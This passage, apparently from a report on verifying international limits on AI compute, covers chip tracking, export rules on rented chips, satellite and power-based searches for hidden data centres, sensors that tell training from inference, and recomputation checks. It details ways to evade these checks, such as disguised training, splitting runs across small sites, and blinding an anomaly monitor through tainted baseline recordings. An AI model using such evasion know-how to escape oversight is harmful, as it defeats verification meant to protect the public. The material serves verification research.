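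As of late 2026, no such system covered a whole country's chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that uses signal delays to estimate where its chips are, but installing it was optional, and smugglers would not install it. Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had also hidden ordinary tracking devices in some server shipments they suspected were headed for China. Tracking shipments this way can expose a smuggling route, but it doesn't help to count the chips in a country.

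The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced American chips sold abroad. According to Mondaq (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by a large majority, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version. It was not yet law in October, and in mid-November senators were still considering proposals to track chips. Even if it passes, it would not cover chips already sold or those made by Huawei. China would also have to accept American tracking functions in its data centres, and its officials already suspect that these functions hide others.

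Location tracking can't identify the large group of chips that data centres rent to customers abroad. If a data centre in Johor rents its chips to a company in Beijing, every location check will still place them in Johor, where they should be.

### The American rule on rented chips

After the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips, they turned to renting them. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS did not say whether renting chips to such an entity counted as an export for it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the largest importers of these chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

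On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule intended to identify who is using such chips. It is the closest thing to a working system of end-user reporting for compute.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, the same figure ChinaTalk gives. With that many chips, a company could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about four months.

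Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives a full account of the conditions. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up the chips at sites that work as a single pool. A customer in Singapore also counts if it is training models for a Chinese company. Suppliers must get information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

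That presumption is useful because BIS doesn't have inspectors in every data centre in Malaysia. It penalises companies that sell there for ignorance. An agreement between governments could use the same idea by treating unexplained chips as violations.

The rule also requires a data centre to get permission if it starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold after buying its chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can apply to chips already installed. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that they have to report every month.

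The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to Lin, BIS guidance of 1 December gives operators that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February to get permission. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not said what factors it will consider in deciding them.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The rented share is higher for advanced models because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. They are also at so few sites that an inspector could visit them all in a week. Three sites in Johor have 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants, and one in Indonesia has most of the rest.

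How much the rule slows China down depends mostly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of rented compute that the rule cuts off sets China's frontier compute back a little over a month by the end of 2028. Cutting off half would set it back five or six months. Lin cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was late and might not appear until early 2027 or after because of the restrictions. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Both predictions come from unnamed sources. GLM-5.5 was also already behind schedule, so the rule can't be the whole reason for its delay.

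Companies could get around the rule in several ways. It does not yet cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts chips used only to rank or recommend products and content. The largest operator in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs a very large recommendation system. Someone would have to examine what a chip is doing to tell whether it is recommending videos or training a chatbot, but the rule relies on an online report from the companies.

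BIS may also have trouble in court. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing crosses a border to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to let it regulate such rentals, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered data centres whose main user was Chinese.

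The rule's larger weakness as a model for a treaty is that the reports come from companies that make money from the customers they report on. Malaysia may provide a second source, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If an operator told BIS that it had 5,000 chips for Chinese customers but drew enough power for 20,000, officials could ask what the other 15,000 were for.

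### Looking for the buildings

Chips that no registry contains still need a building, electricity and cooling. With its share of the server, the network and the cooling, each H100 needs about 1.4 kW, roughly twice what the chip itself uses. A secret site with 100,000 chips would therefore draw about 140 MW, and one with 760 chips about 1 MW. (Other estimates are somewhat lower. Scher and Thiergart give 6 MW for 5,000 chips, or 1.2 kW each.)

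Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. Data centres need rows of cooling equipment that few other buildings have, and infrared cameras can pick up their heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite pictures to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. They equate this with about 10,000 H100s, but at 1.4 kW per chip it is closer to 7,000.

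Wasil and colleagues mention that a government could try to hide a data centre's heat by building it underground or pumping the heat into a lake or the sea. Some people also worry about underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines how well heat sensors, sonar and cameras could find them, but notes that it is uncertain whether they can be built on the scale that frontier training requires.

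Power use is another clue. An intelligence agency might obtain data from the electricity grid, or the two sides might agree to install meters. A steady draw of 140 MW, for example, would show that a supposed cold store is something else. However, a government can put the data centre inside a power plant, so that the electricity never reaches the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens or hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think it would be difficult but feasible for a state to secretly supply a training run that way.

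Purchases can reveal an undeclared data centre before it is built. Customs records might show more chips entering a region than its declared data centres need, and banks can report unusual payments. A data centre also needs transformers, cooling units and network equipment, whose suppliers may be less experienced at keeping secrets than chip smugglers. But the buyer can make all these purchases through shell companies, as smugglers do, and customs records don't help if the chips are made in the same country.

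People are the only source of information about undeclared sites that doesn't depend much on a site's size. Electricians, guards and engineers know about a site even if it draws little power, though a small site has fewer of them. Governments can pay for such information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and in 2018 it awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed how the bank Merrill Lynch misused its customers' money.

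A Chinese technician would probably not claim such a reward. Many AI staff in China already need permission to travel, and a state running a secret project would watch its workers closely. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, so that nobody has to come forward. If inspectors choose the names at random and see everyone alone, the authorities can't tell from the interview schedule who has talked. They can still coach people, or omit a secret site's staff from the list, as well as its chips. American engineers would find it easier to speak up, so this method would reveal more about the United States than about China.

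The table combines these limits with the time each site would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column is a judgement about which methods would probably work.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Likely ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | Satellites, power data, purchases, staff |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 9½ months | Satellites, if nobody has hidden the cooling; purchases, staff |
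| 5,000 | 7 MW | 19 months | Chip records, staff; satellites only if they already know where to look |
| 760 | 1 MW | 10 years | Chip records, staff |
| 16 | 22 kW | About 500 years | Chip records, with luck |

A single hidden site with 5,000 chips is unlikely to exceed a training limit of 10²⁶ operations, but twenty such sites could do so by sharing a training run. Each site would be too small to find reliably by satellite.

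### Whether to track chips or data centres

Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres as one of the two things verification has to detect, and they call infrared images "particularly promising" because heat is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart agree that governments should watch construction, but they prefer tracking chips, which they expect to be more reliable against a state that is trying to cheat.

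Wasil and colleagues disagree with Scher and Thiergart mainly about small sites. No one can hide 140 MW of heat, so Wasil and colleagues are right about a single large cluster. But Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating government would divide a training run among many sites, each with about as many chips as an ordinary data centre could hold. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW in 2023. In 2024, more than four-fifths of the electricity used by data centres went to purposes other than AI. A satellite could find all of these buildings without showing which ones contained AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise any difference in cooling fairly easily.

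Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would be difficult because some run classified government networks, and neither the US nor China would want the other's inspectors there. The inspectors would be looking for AI chips anyway, so Scher and Thiergart think it is simpler to start with the chips. Fewer than 20 factories worldwide are needed to make them.

As chips become more efficient, power use will also become a weaker clue to undeclared clusters, though serial numbers will be no harder to read. The computation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a cluster matching the performance of 100,000 H100s would need only about 21 MW in four years and less than 10 MW in under six.

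Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking at what size each part of a control system stops working. They think inspectors could keep watching declared chips and tracking new ones even if the limit became very low, although it would cost more. The search for hidden sites would fail first, because small sites look like other buildings and there are so many to search.

This is a good case for tracking new chips, but following chips from the factory can't reveal a stock that China or the United States built up before the agreement. Chinese factories would also have to admit inspectors before their chips could enter the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, which Beijing would be very unlikely to accept while Washington restricts its imports.

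So the search for buildings matters most at the beginning. If every factory were under watch, a country could no longer add to its secret stock, and inspectors would only have to find what it had hidden before signing. They could spend several years on the search, while hidden chips broke down and could not be replaced. But training methods would also improve during that time. At the measured rate of improvement, threefold a year, 5,000 hidden chips could do as much after three years as 135,000 could on the day of signing, if they all still worked. A stock that was too small to worry about during the negotiations might therefore become a serious violation before anyone found it.

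## Telling training from other work with physical sensors

Once inspectors have found a country's chips, they still need to check the operator's account of what the chips are doing, and to do so without relying on its software. A meter on the power supply or a clamp around a cable might make this possible, because training and inference use electricity and network cables differently.

### What training looks like from outside

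Chips that train a model together work in step, all calculating for part of each cycle and then exchanging gradients. Their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange and jumps when the next cycle begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the length of a cycle at about one second, with calculation taking up 55% to 80% of it.

Inference can also draw a lot of power, but its power draw usually lacks the regular cycle seen in training, because requests arrive at random and the software adds new ones and removes finished ones at every step.

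The exchange also shows up in network traffic. At two bytes per weight, the gradients for a model with 100 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, while a 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes of text. The difference is much less clear inside a small group of chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that share it have to exchange a lot of data even to answer questions.

A large training run also occupies the same thousands of chips day and night for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot falls while its users sleep. Scher and Thiergart think this clue is unlikely to work between states. A cloud company can notice a customer who rents thousands of chips, but a government that controls all the customers can divide a run into jobs that look unrelated.

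### Five places to measure

| Where | What it can show | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power entering the building | The beat of a large synchronised run | The operator and its government, for one sealed meter | Other regular work has a similar beat |
| Power entering a rack | Which racks are working in step | The operator, for a meter on every rack | Many more meters to protect |
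| Current to one chip | The kind of work, within seconds | The operator, for a coil inside every server | A fast sensor may also pick up secrets |
| Traffic between racks | The size and timing of exchanges | The operator, for taps on its network | Serving large models can also move a lot of data |
| Counters on the chip | Power, temperature, memory use and data transfers | The operator, and the chipmaker if the readings are to be secure | The operator's software can falsify them |

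Putting a meter on each rack is a compromise between one meter for the whole building and a coil on every chip. At 72 chips to a rack, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 rack meters. But the 2026 studies either simulated a whole building or tested at most eight chips at a time, so they don't show how accurate a rack meter would be.

### One meter for a whole building

The cycle length of a training run is never perfectly constant. One overheated chip or congested cable makes all the other chips wait, so the length varies over seconds or hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the cycle length was constant, but only 23% when it varied a lot.

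They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. A program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in every piece. It then looks for the strongest path through the frequencies from one piece to the next, with a penalty for large jumps. Training leaves a path that stands out, while inference leaves only noise, which gets a low score.

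This method found at least 96% of the runs that no one had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over at most half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Combining the scores over each day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

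The researchers also tried eight ways to hide training, and most had little effect. The best one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the meter ran. This method also nearly doubled the compute needed to train a small model to the same standard. Few companies would accept using that much more compute, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might.

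All these detection rates come from simulated readings. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers built their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real data centre. The size of a real cluster should make training easier to detect, because N chips working in step produce a beat N times as strong as one chip's, while unrelated fluctuations in the individual chips grow only by about the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the beat is 10,000 times as strong and the fluctuations are only about 100 times as large.

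False alarms from honest work may be harder to avoid. A company that runs a model over a large batch of documents may repeat the same steps at regular intervals, as may servers that only read prompts. An alarm shows only that something in the building follows a regular schedule, and inspectors still have to find out what the work is.

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on what an operator could hide, which in words is:

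**Most hidden work = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ least energy per hidden operation**

The uncertainty is large because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The limit can exceed 1 because chips work faster on shorter numbers. In a test, the researchers hid 0.41 times that full-speed amount.

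Re-running the declared work on trusted chips would lower the limit to 0.34, but only if inspectors also knew the clock speed, which they cannot yet measure securely. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead lower it to 0.059. Nobody has shown that this fraction holds for 100,000 H100s, but if it did, the operator could still hide 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half months.

### Current and counters on single chips

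A coil around one chip's power cable gives a much more detailed record. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current of an Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

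The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor does less work and draws less current.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. For each one, they trained a classifier on examples of the other three. This detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

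Operators have good reason to object to such coils, because other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models. A slower sensor would presumably reveal less, and inspectors could probably accept one, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256.

Nvidia's chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, which software can read without slowing the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and recognised at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. It also mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300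 chips at an honest site with 10,000.

The tests covered 20 families of evasion. The classifier averaged 92% on families it had not seen, but only 43% on the hardest. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

These results assume that the readings are genuine, but the operator's software collects them and could send false ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy in which a protected part of the chip takes the measurements and signs them with a secret key. According to Kimpson and colleagues, secure monitoring of this kind does not exist yet.

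### Measuring and limiting traffic between chips

Inspectors can tap the cables between servers and racks more easily than the links inside a server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the traffic at around 100 gigabytes a second on the outer cables and terabytes a second on the inner ones. Encryption could hide the contents, but inspectors don't need to read them to count bytes. (They would if they wanted to re-run the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic for later checks where it enters and leaves the data centre.)

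The two governments could agree to limit the traffic instead of measuring it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with slow connections to the outside. Inspectors could check these groups with cameras and special network equipment, without seeing any code.

Suppose each group's outside connection carries one gigabit per second. Sending 200 gigabytes of gradients through it would take about 27 minutes, while a normal training cycle takes about a second. If the same group answered questions at 100,000 tokens a second, the text would need about three megabits per second, or 0.3% of the connection.

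The limit of 128 chips would affect most honest users fairly little at first. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), copper cables at the highest speeds reach only about a metre, so today's groups of fast-linked chips already have to fit in a single rack of 72 to 144. But this size also holds back inference, and optical links could connect more than 1,152 chips. The limit would keep customers from getting that improvement.

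Operators would lose flexibility too. Loading a model the size of DeepSeek V3 through the slow connection would take about an hour and a half, so they couldn't quickly switch a group to another model when demand changed. Video services would need a faster connection than text services. Scientists who run simulations across many racks would need separate sites that are inspected more closely.

Training methods that need less communication could defeat the limit, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such methods as one of the main difficulties of verification. Without such a limit, engineers have little need for these methods at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimated that moving data would begin to seriously slow a three-month run only above about 10²⁸ FLOP. A treaty that restricted the links would give engineers a strong reason to improve these methods.

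The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical about inference-only checks in general. Its author would trust them to slow training substantially only if they met at least one very strict condition, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and knew of no prototype that met any such condition.

### Kimpson's test of permitted work

A classifier that looks for training may miss a disguise its designers did not foresee. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors instead record the physical signals while watching the operator run its permitted work, and later investigate anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on a single H200 and found no earlier test with external sensors.

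He recorded 23.4 hours of current in the chip's power cable with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop clamped around the cable that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. During that time the chip was idle, ran or trained a small model, or did non-AI work. Some runs used one of five strategies to hide training.

The detector worked in four steps:

1. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that depend on the shape of the signal and not its size.
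2. A program called an isolation forest learned only from permitted work, which consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating answers. It repeatedly divided the windows at random. A window unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few divisions and gets a high score.
3. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set a threshold that 5% of their windows exceeded.
4. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, with a new window starting every second.

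The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training, although it had never seen an example. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on recordings from a separate day, with 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably because of the previous one, and Kimpson left these out of the delay.)

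The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm went off. The chip spent less than half an hour generating answers, and the monitor raised no false alarms during that time.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on labelled examples of training from the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during the half-hour of inference. Two classifiers that he built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did much worse on his own recordings. One entirely missed a disguised run, and the other labelled all the prompt-reading as training. Kimpson's versions had not fully matched the published accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's data, so the comparison is not quite fair to Gargiulo and Kulp, but it shows the risk of using a classifier on work it was not trained on.

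An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The detector also flagged a run that performed all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing.

### How a bad recording can blind the monitor

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of permitted work, and inspectors would easily notice some mistakes in them. When Kimpson left out idling altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

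A more dangerous failure occurred when the program learned only from recordings of answer generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. The program had no examples of idle chips to learn from, so it gave the idle windows high scores. To keep only 5% of windows above the threshold, it had to be raised from 0.569 to 0.786, which was higher than the scores of the hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so inspectors at an honest site would have thought it was working perfectly.

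An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by training while inspectors make the recordings. Training in the recordings used to set the threshold raises the threshold, and training in the recordings the program learns from makes the program treat training as normal. In either case the monitor no longer flags training, and a fairly small share of training in the recordings can be enough to cause this.

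Inspectors can test a monitor that raises no alarms by running some training themselves. The blinded monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test would have exposed it. But in another case, corrupted recordings hid one kind of disguised training while the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so the test has to resemble the training inspectors are worried about.

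They also need to control the chip while they record, and to record on several days. Checks against a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check a warhead against a reference warhead only if they know the reference is real.

### From one chip to 10,000

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. This estimate rests on a single alarm, so the real figure could be very different. For a chip that is generating answers, Kimpson's data are consistent with anything from zero to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or up to 63,000 an hour for the whole site.

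For a site with 10,000 chips to have only one false alarm a day, each chip could give one only about every 27 years on average. If all the chips did known permitted work for three days without an alarm, inspectors could be 95% confident that the rate was low enough.

Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large secret run would affect many chips at once. If false alarms were independent and lasted ten seconds each, about three of the 10,000 chips would be giving one at any moment. Inspectors could then safely wait to respond until 50 chips were giving alarms at once. A secret run on fewer than 50 H100s would need about 160 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, although it could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in about 19 months.

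However, false alarms may not be independent. The detector wrongly flagged five answer-generation windows, all at the start of a run, so restarting a site after a software update might cause false alarms on many chips at once. A new model could do the same until inspectors had recorded it.

Kimpson's test also did not establish whether a recording from one chip would work for another, even of the same type. In their work on hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use agreed to within 2% to 3% across A100s of the same model, which is encouraging. But all the hardware experiments described here used Nvidia chips. Inspectors in China would also have to monitor Huawei chips and may need new recordings for each type.

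A whole cluster would be harder to monitor than the single chip Kimpson tested. His model had only 168 million weights and did three kinds of permitted work, while a real operator serves many models to a changing number of users. He did not test one coil on several chips, or an operator who studies the detector and then adjusts a disguise.

His recordings also don't show what happens over months, as chips age and the weather changes. Answer generation looked much the same over five days, but idling changed. The detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% the next day.

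Changes in AI development could make these sensors less useful even if they become more accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Reinforcement learning already blurs it by training on answers that models generate, and a power sensor could not show whether a model's answers were going to customers or being used to train the next model.

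## Checking declared work by recomputation and cryptographic proof

A sensor on a power cable can show that a chip is probably running a model, but not which model or whether the operator has described the work truthfully. To check this, inspectors can use recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work on chips they trust. If they get the same result, the declaration was probably true. Operators can also attach a mathematical proof to their results, and inspectors can check the proof without repeating the work.

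### Shavit's proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs by recomputation. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works like this:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip pauses it and takes a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. If the operator could predict the moment, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
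2. The operator keeps a transcript of every run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and saved states of the whole model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors fingerprints of these files, so that it can't change them later without anyone noticing.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and collect the stored fingerprints. The operator has to say which transcript each fingerprint belongs to.
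4. The operator loads the real files into a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match their fingerprints.
5. Inspectors choose segments of the run at random. For each segment, the cluster starts from one saved state, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved state.
6. The cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on total FLOP, and reports only the outcome. The inspectors never see the weights or the data.

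Shavit estimated the staff this would take for a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, so inspections would take perhaps 470 people if those chips were as fast as the ones in the estimate.

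### A run in 10,000 segments

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for a 29-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It saves the model's state about every four minutes, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. Inspectors choose 300 segments to re-run, which takes 3% of the original compute. A trusted cluster of 3,000 H100s could do this in another 29 days.

If 1% of the segments are false, the sampling formula gives the inspectors a 95% chance of choosing at least one false segment, and they would choose three on average. The developer also has to store every saved state until the inspectors have chosen their sample. A saved state includes the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them, about 12 bytes per weight in total. For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, each state would take up about 8 terabytes, and all 10,000 would take up 80 petabytes. If the inspectors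 chose some segments every day, the developer would have to store only a few hundred states at a time, plus the chosen ones.

The sample is much worse at finding a single false segment, which it would include only 3% of the time. One false segment could be enough for serious cheating. A developer could secretly train a model elsewhere and insert its weights halfway through the declared run, and every other segment would still repeat correctly. Inspectors can reduce this risk by having the cluster measure how far the weights moved in each segment, which takes very little compute. An insertion would probably show up as a large jump, so the cluster should re-run the segments with the largest jumps as well as the random sample. The developer could avoid a large jump by spreading the change over a hundred segments, but the random sample would then probably include at least one of them.

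It is harder to deal with a false transcript whose segments all repeat correctly. Shavit adapted his scheme from an earlier method for proving who had trained a model, and researchers have since found ways to fool that method. A government might also be willing to spend more compute on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests several precautions:

- The starting weights must come from an agreed random-number generator, so that a developer can't present the second half of a long run as a new, shorter one.
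- The developer lodges fingerprints of its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know what the weights will be.
- Inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

Shavit did not claim that these precautions were enough and left a provably secure method as an open problem. Developers can't submit in advance the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, and this gap has grown since 2023 as developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning. Inspectors could instead record the attempts as the model makes them and check a sample the same way they would check answers to customers.

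### Moving the recorder from the chip to the cable

Shavit's scheme needs chips with special logging software and the security features to protect it. Many chips already in use have neither. AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling. He knew of no simple way for the software to distinguish this from AI work, so some chips would have to be exempt.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes moving the recording outside the chips. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, takes a fingerprint of everything that passes and sends the signed fingerprints to the inspectors. The operator stores the traffic itself, and no confidential data leaves its facility, even in encrypted form. The inspectors later choose fingerprints at random, and the operator must bring the matching traffic into a sealed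 room on site. Computers in the room rerun the declared program and report only what the two sides have agreed to disclose.

A tap also records work that the operator might prefer not to declare. If a server sends out a message, the operator has to name a program and an input that would have produced it. Cankaya wants to identify every calculation a model makes, because the total FLOP of a run would not show whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as large-scale fraud.

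Engineers could in principle build this system from parts they can already buy. Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The taps would be simple enough that each side could build its own, and the two sides could then compare fingerprints. These are targets, and nobody has tested the complete design. Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists would find its mistakes.

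In the online version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, which includes readers' comments, Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This is less ambitious than Shavit's plan but much easier to try. A server can re-run an answer in seconds, while re-running a four-minute segment of the training run above would take 3,000 H100s more than two hours.

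### Why an honest repeat gives a different answer

Repeating a calculation on the same model with the same input often produces slightly different numbers, even if nobody has cheated. Chips round after each step, so the result depends on the order of additions. For example, if a chip that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

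The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, which then changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose its highest-scoring word.

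DiFR is a method for telling such differences from cheating. At each step, a model gives every possible token a score. The server adds a random number to each score to vary the model's answers, then chooses the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Inspectors who know the seed can add the same numbers.

The inspectors feed the operator's whole answer into their own copy of the model and calculate for each token:

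**Gap = highest total in the inspectors' calculation − total for the token the operator reported**

If both sides chose the same token, the gap is zero. This happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest repeats. Suppose that, after "The sky is", the inspectors' totals are 8.2 for "grey", 8.1 for "blue" and 3.0 for "green". If the operator reported "blue", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If the operator reported "green", the gap is 5.2, which almost certainly means it did something other than the work it declared.

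To set the tolerance, inspectors run the declared model on every type of chip and software they are willing to accept. They cap the largest gaps, so that a single odd token can't decide the result, and average the gaps over batches of tokens. Then they choose a threshold that few of these batches exceed. Some false alarms will remain, as they do with power meters, but inspectors can rule most of them out by testing more answers from the same server.

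Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. The method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's working memory had been compressed, to eight bits. For the largest model, it could reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the answers when both sides used the same chips and software, but not when the honest examples came from several types of chip.

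Inspectors can often check an answer three to five times as fast as a model can write it, because they already have the complete text and their chips can process all of its tokens at once instead of one by one. The check needs the model's weights, so it has to take place in the sealed room if the weights are secret. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the check on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts an answer and a larger one corrects it.

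A related method compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect from two tokens that the model has been compressed to four bits. But an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and hand over a record that passes the check. The record shows that the declared model processed the text, not that the model generated it, so inspectors would need both methods.

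### What a liar could hide in the tolerance

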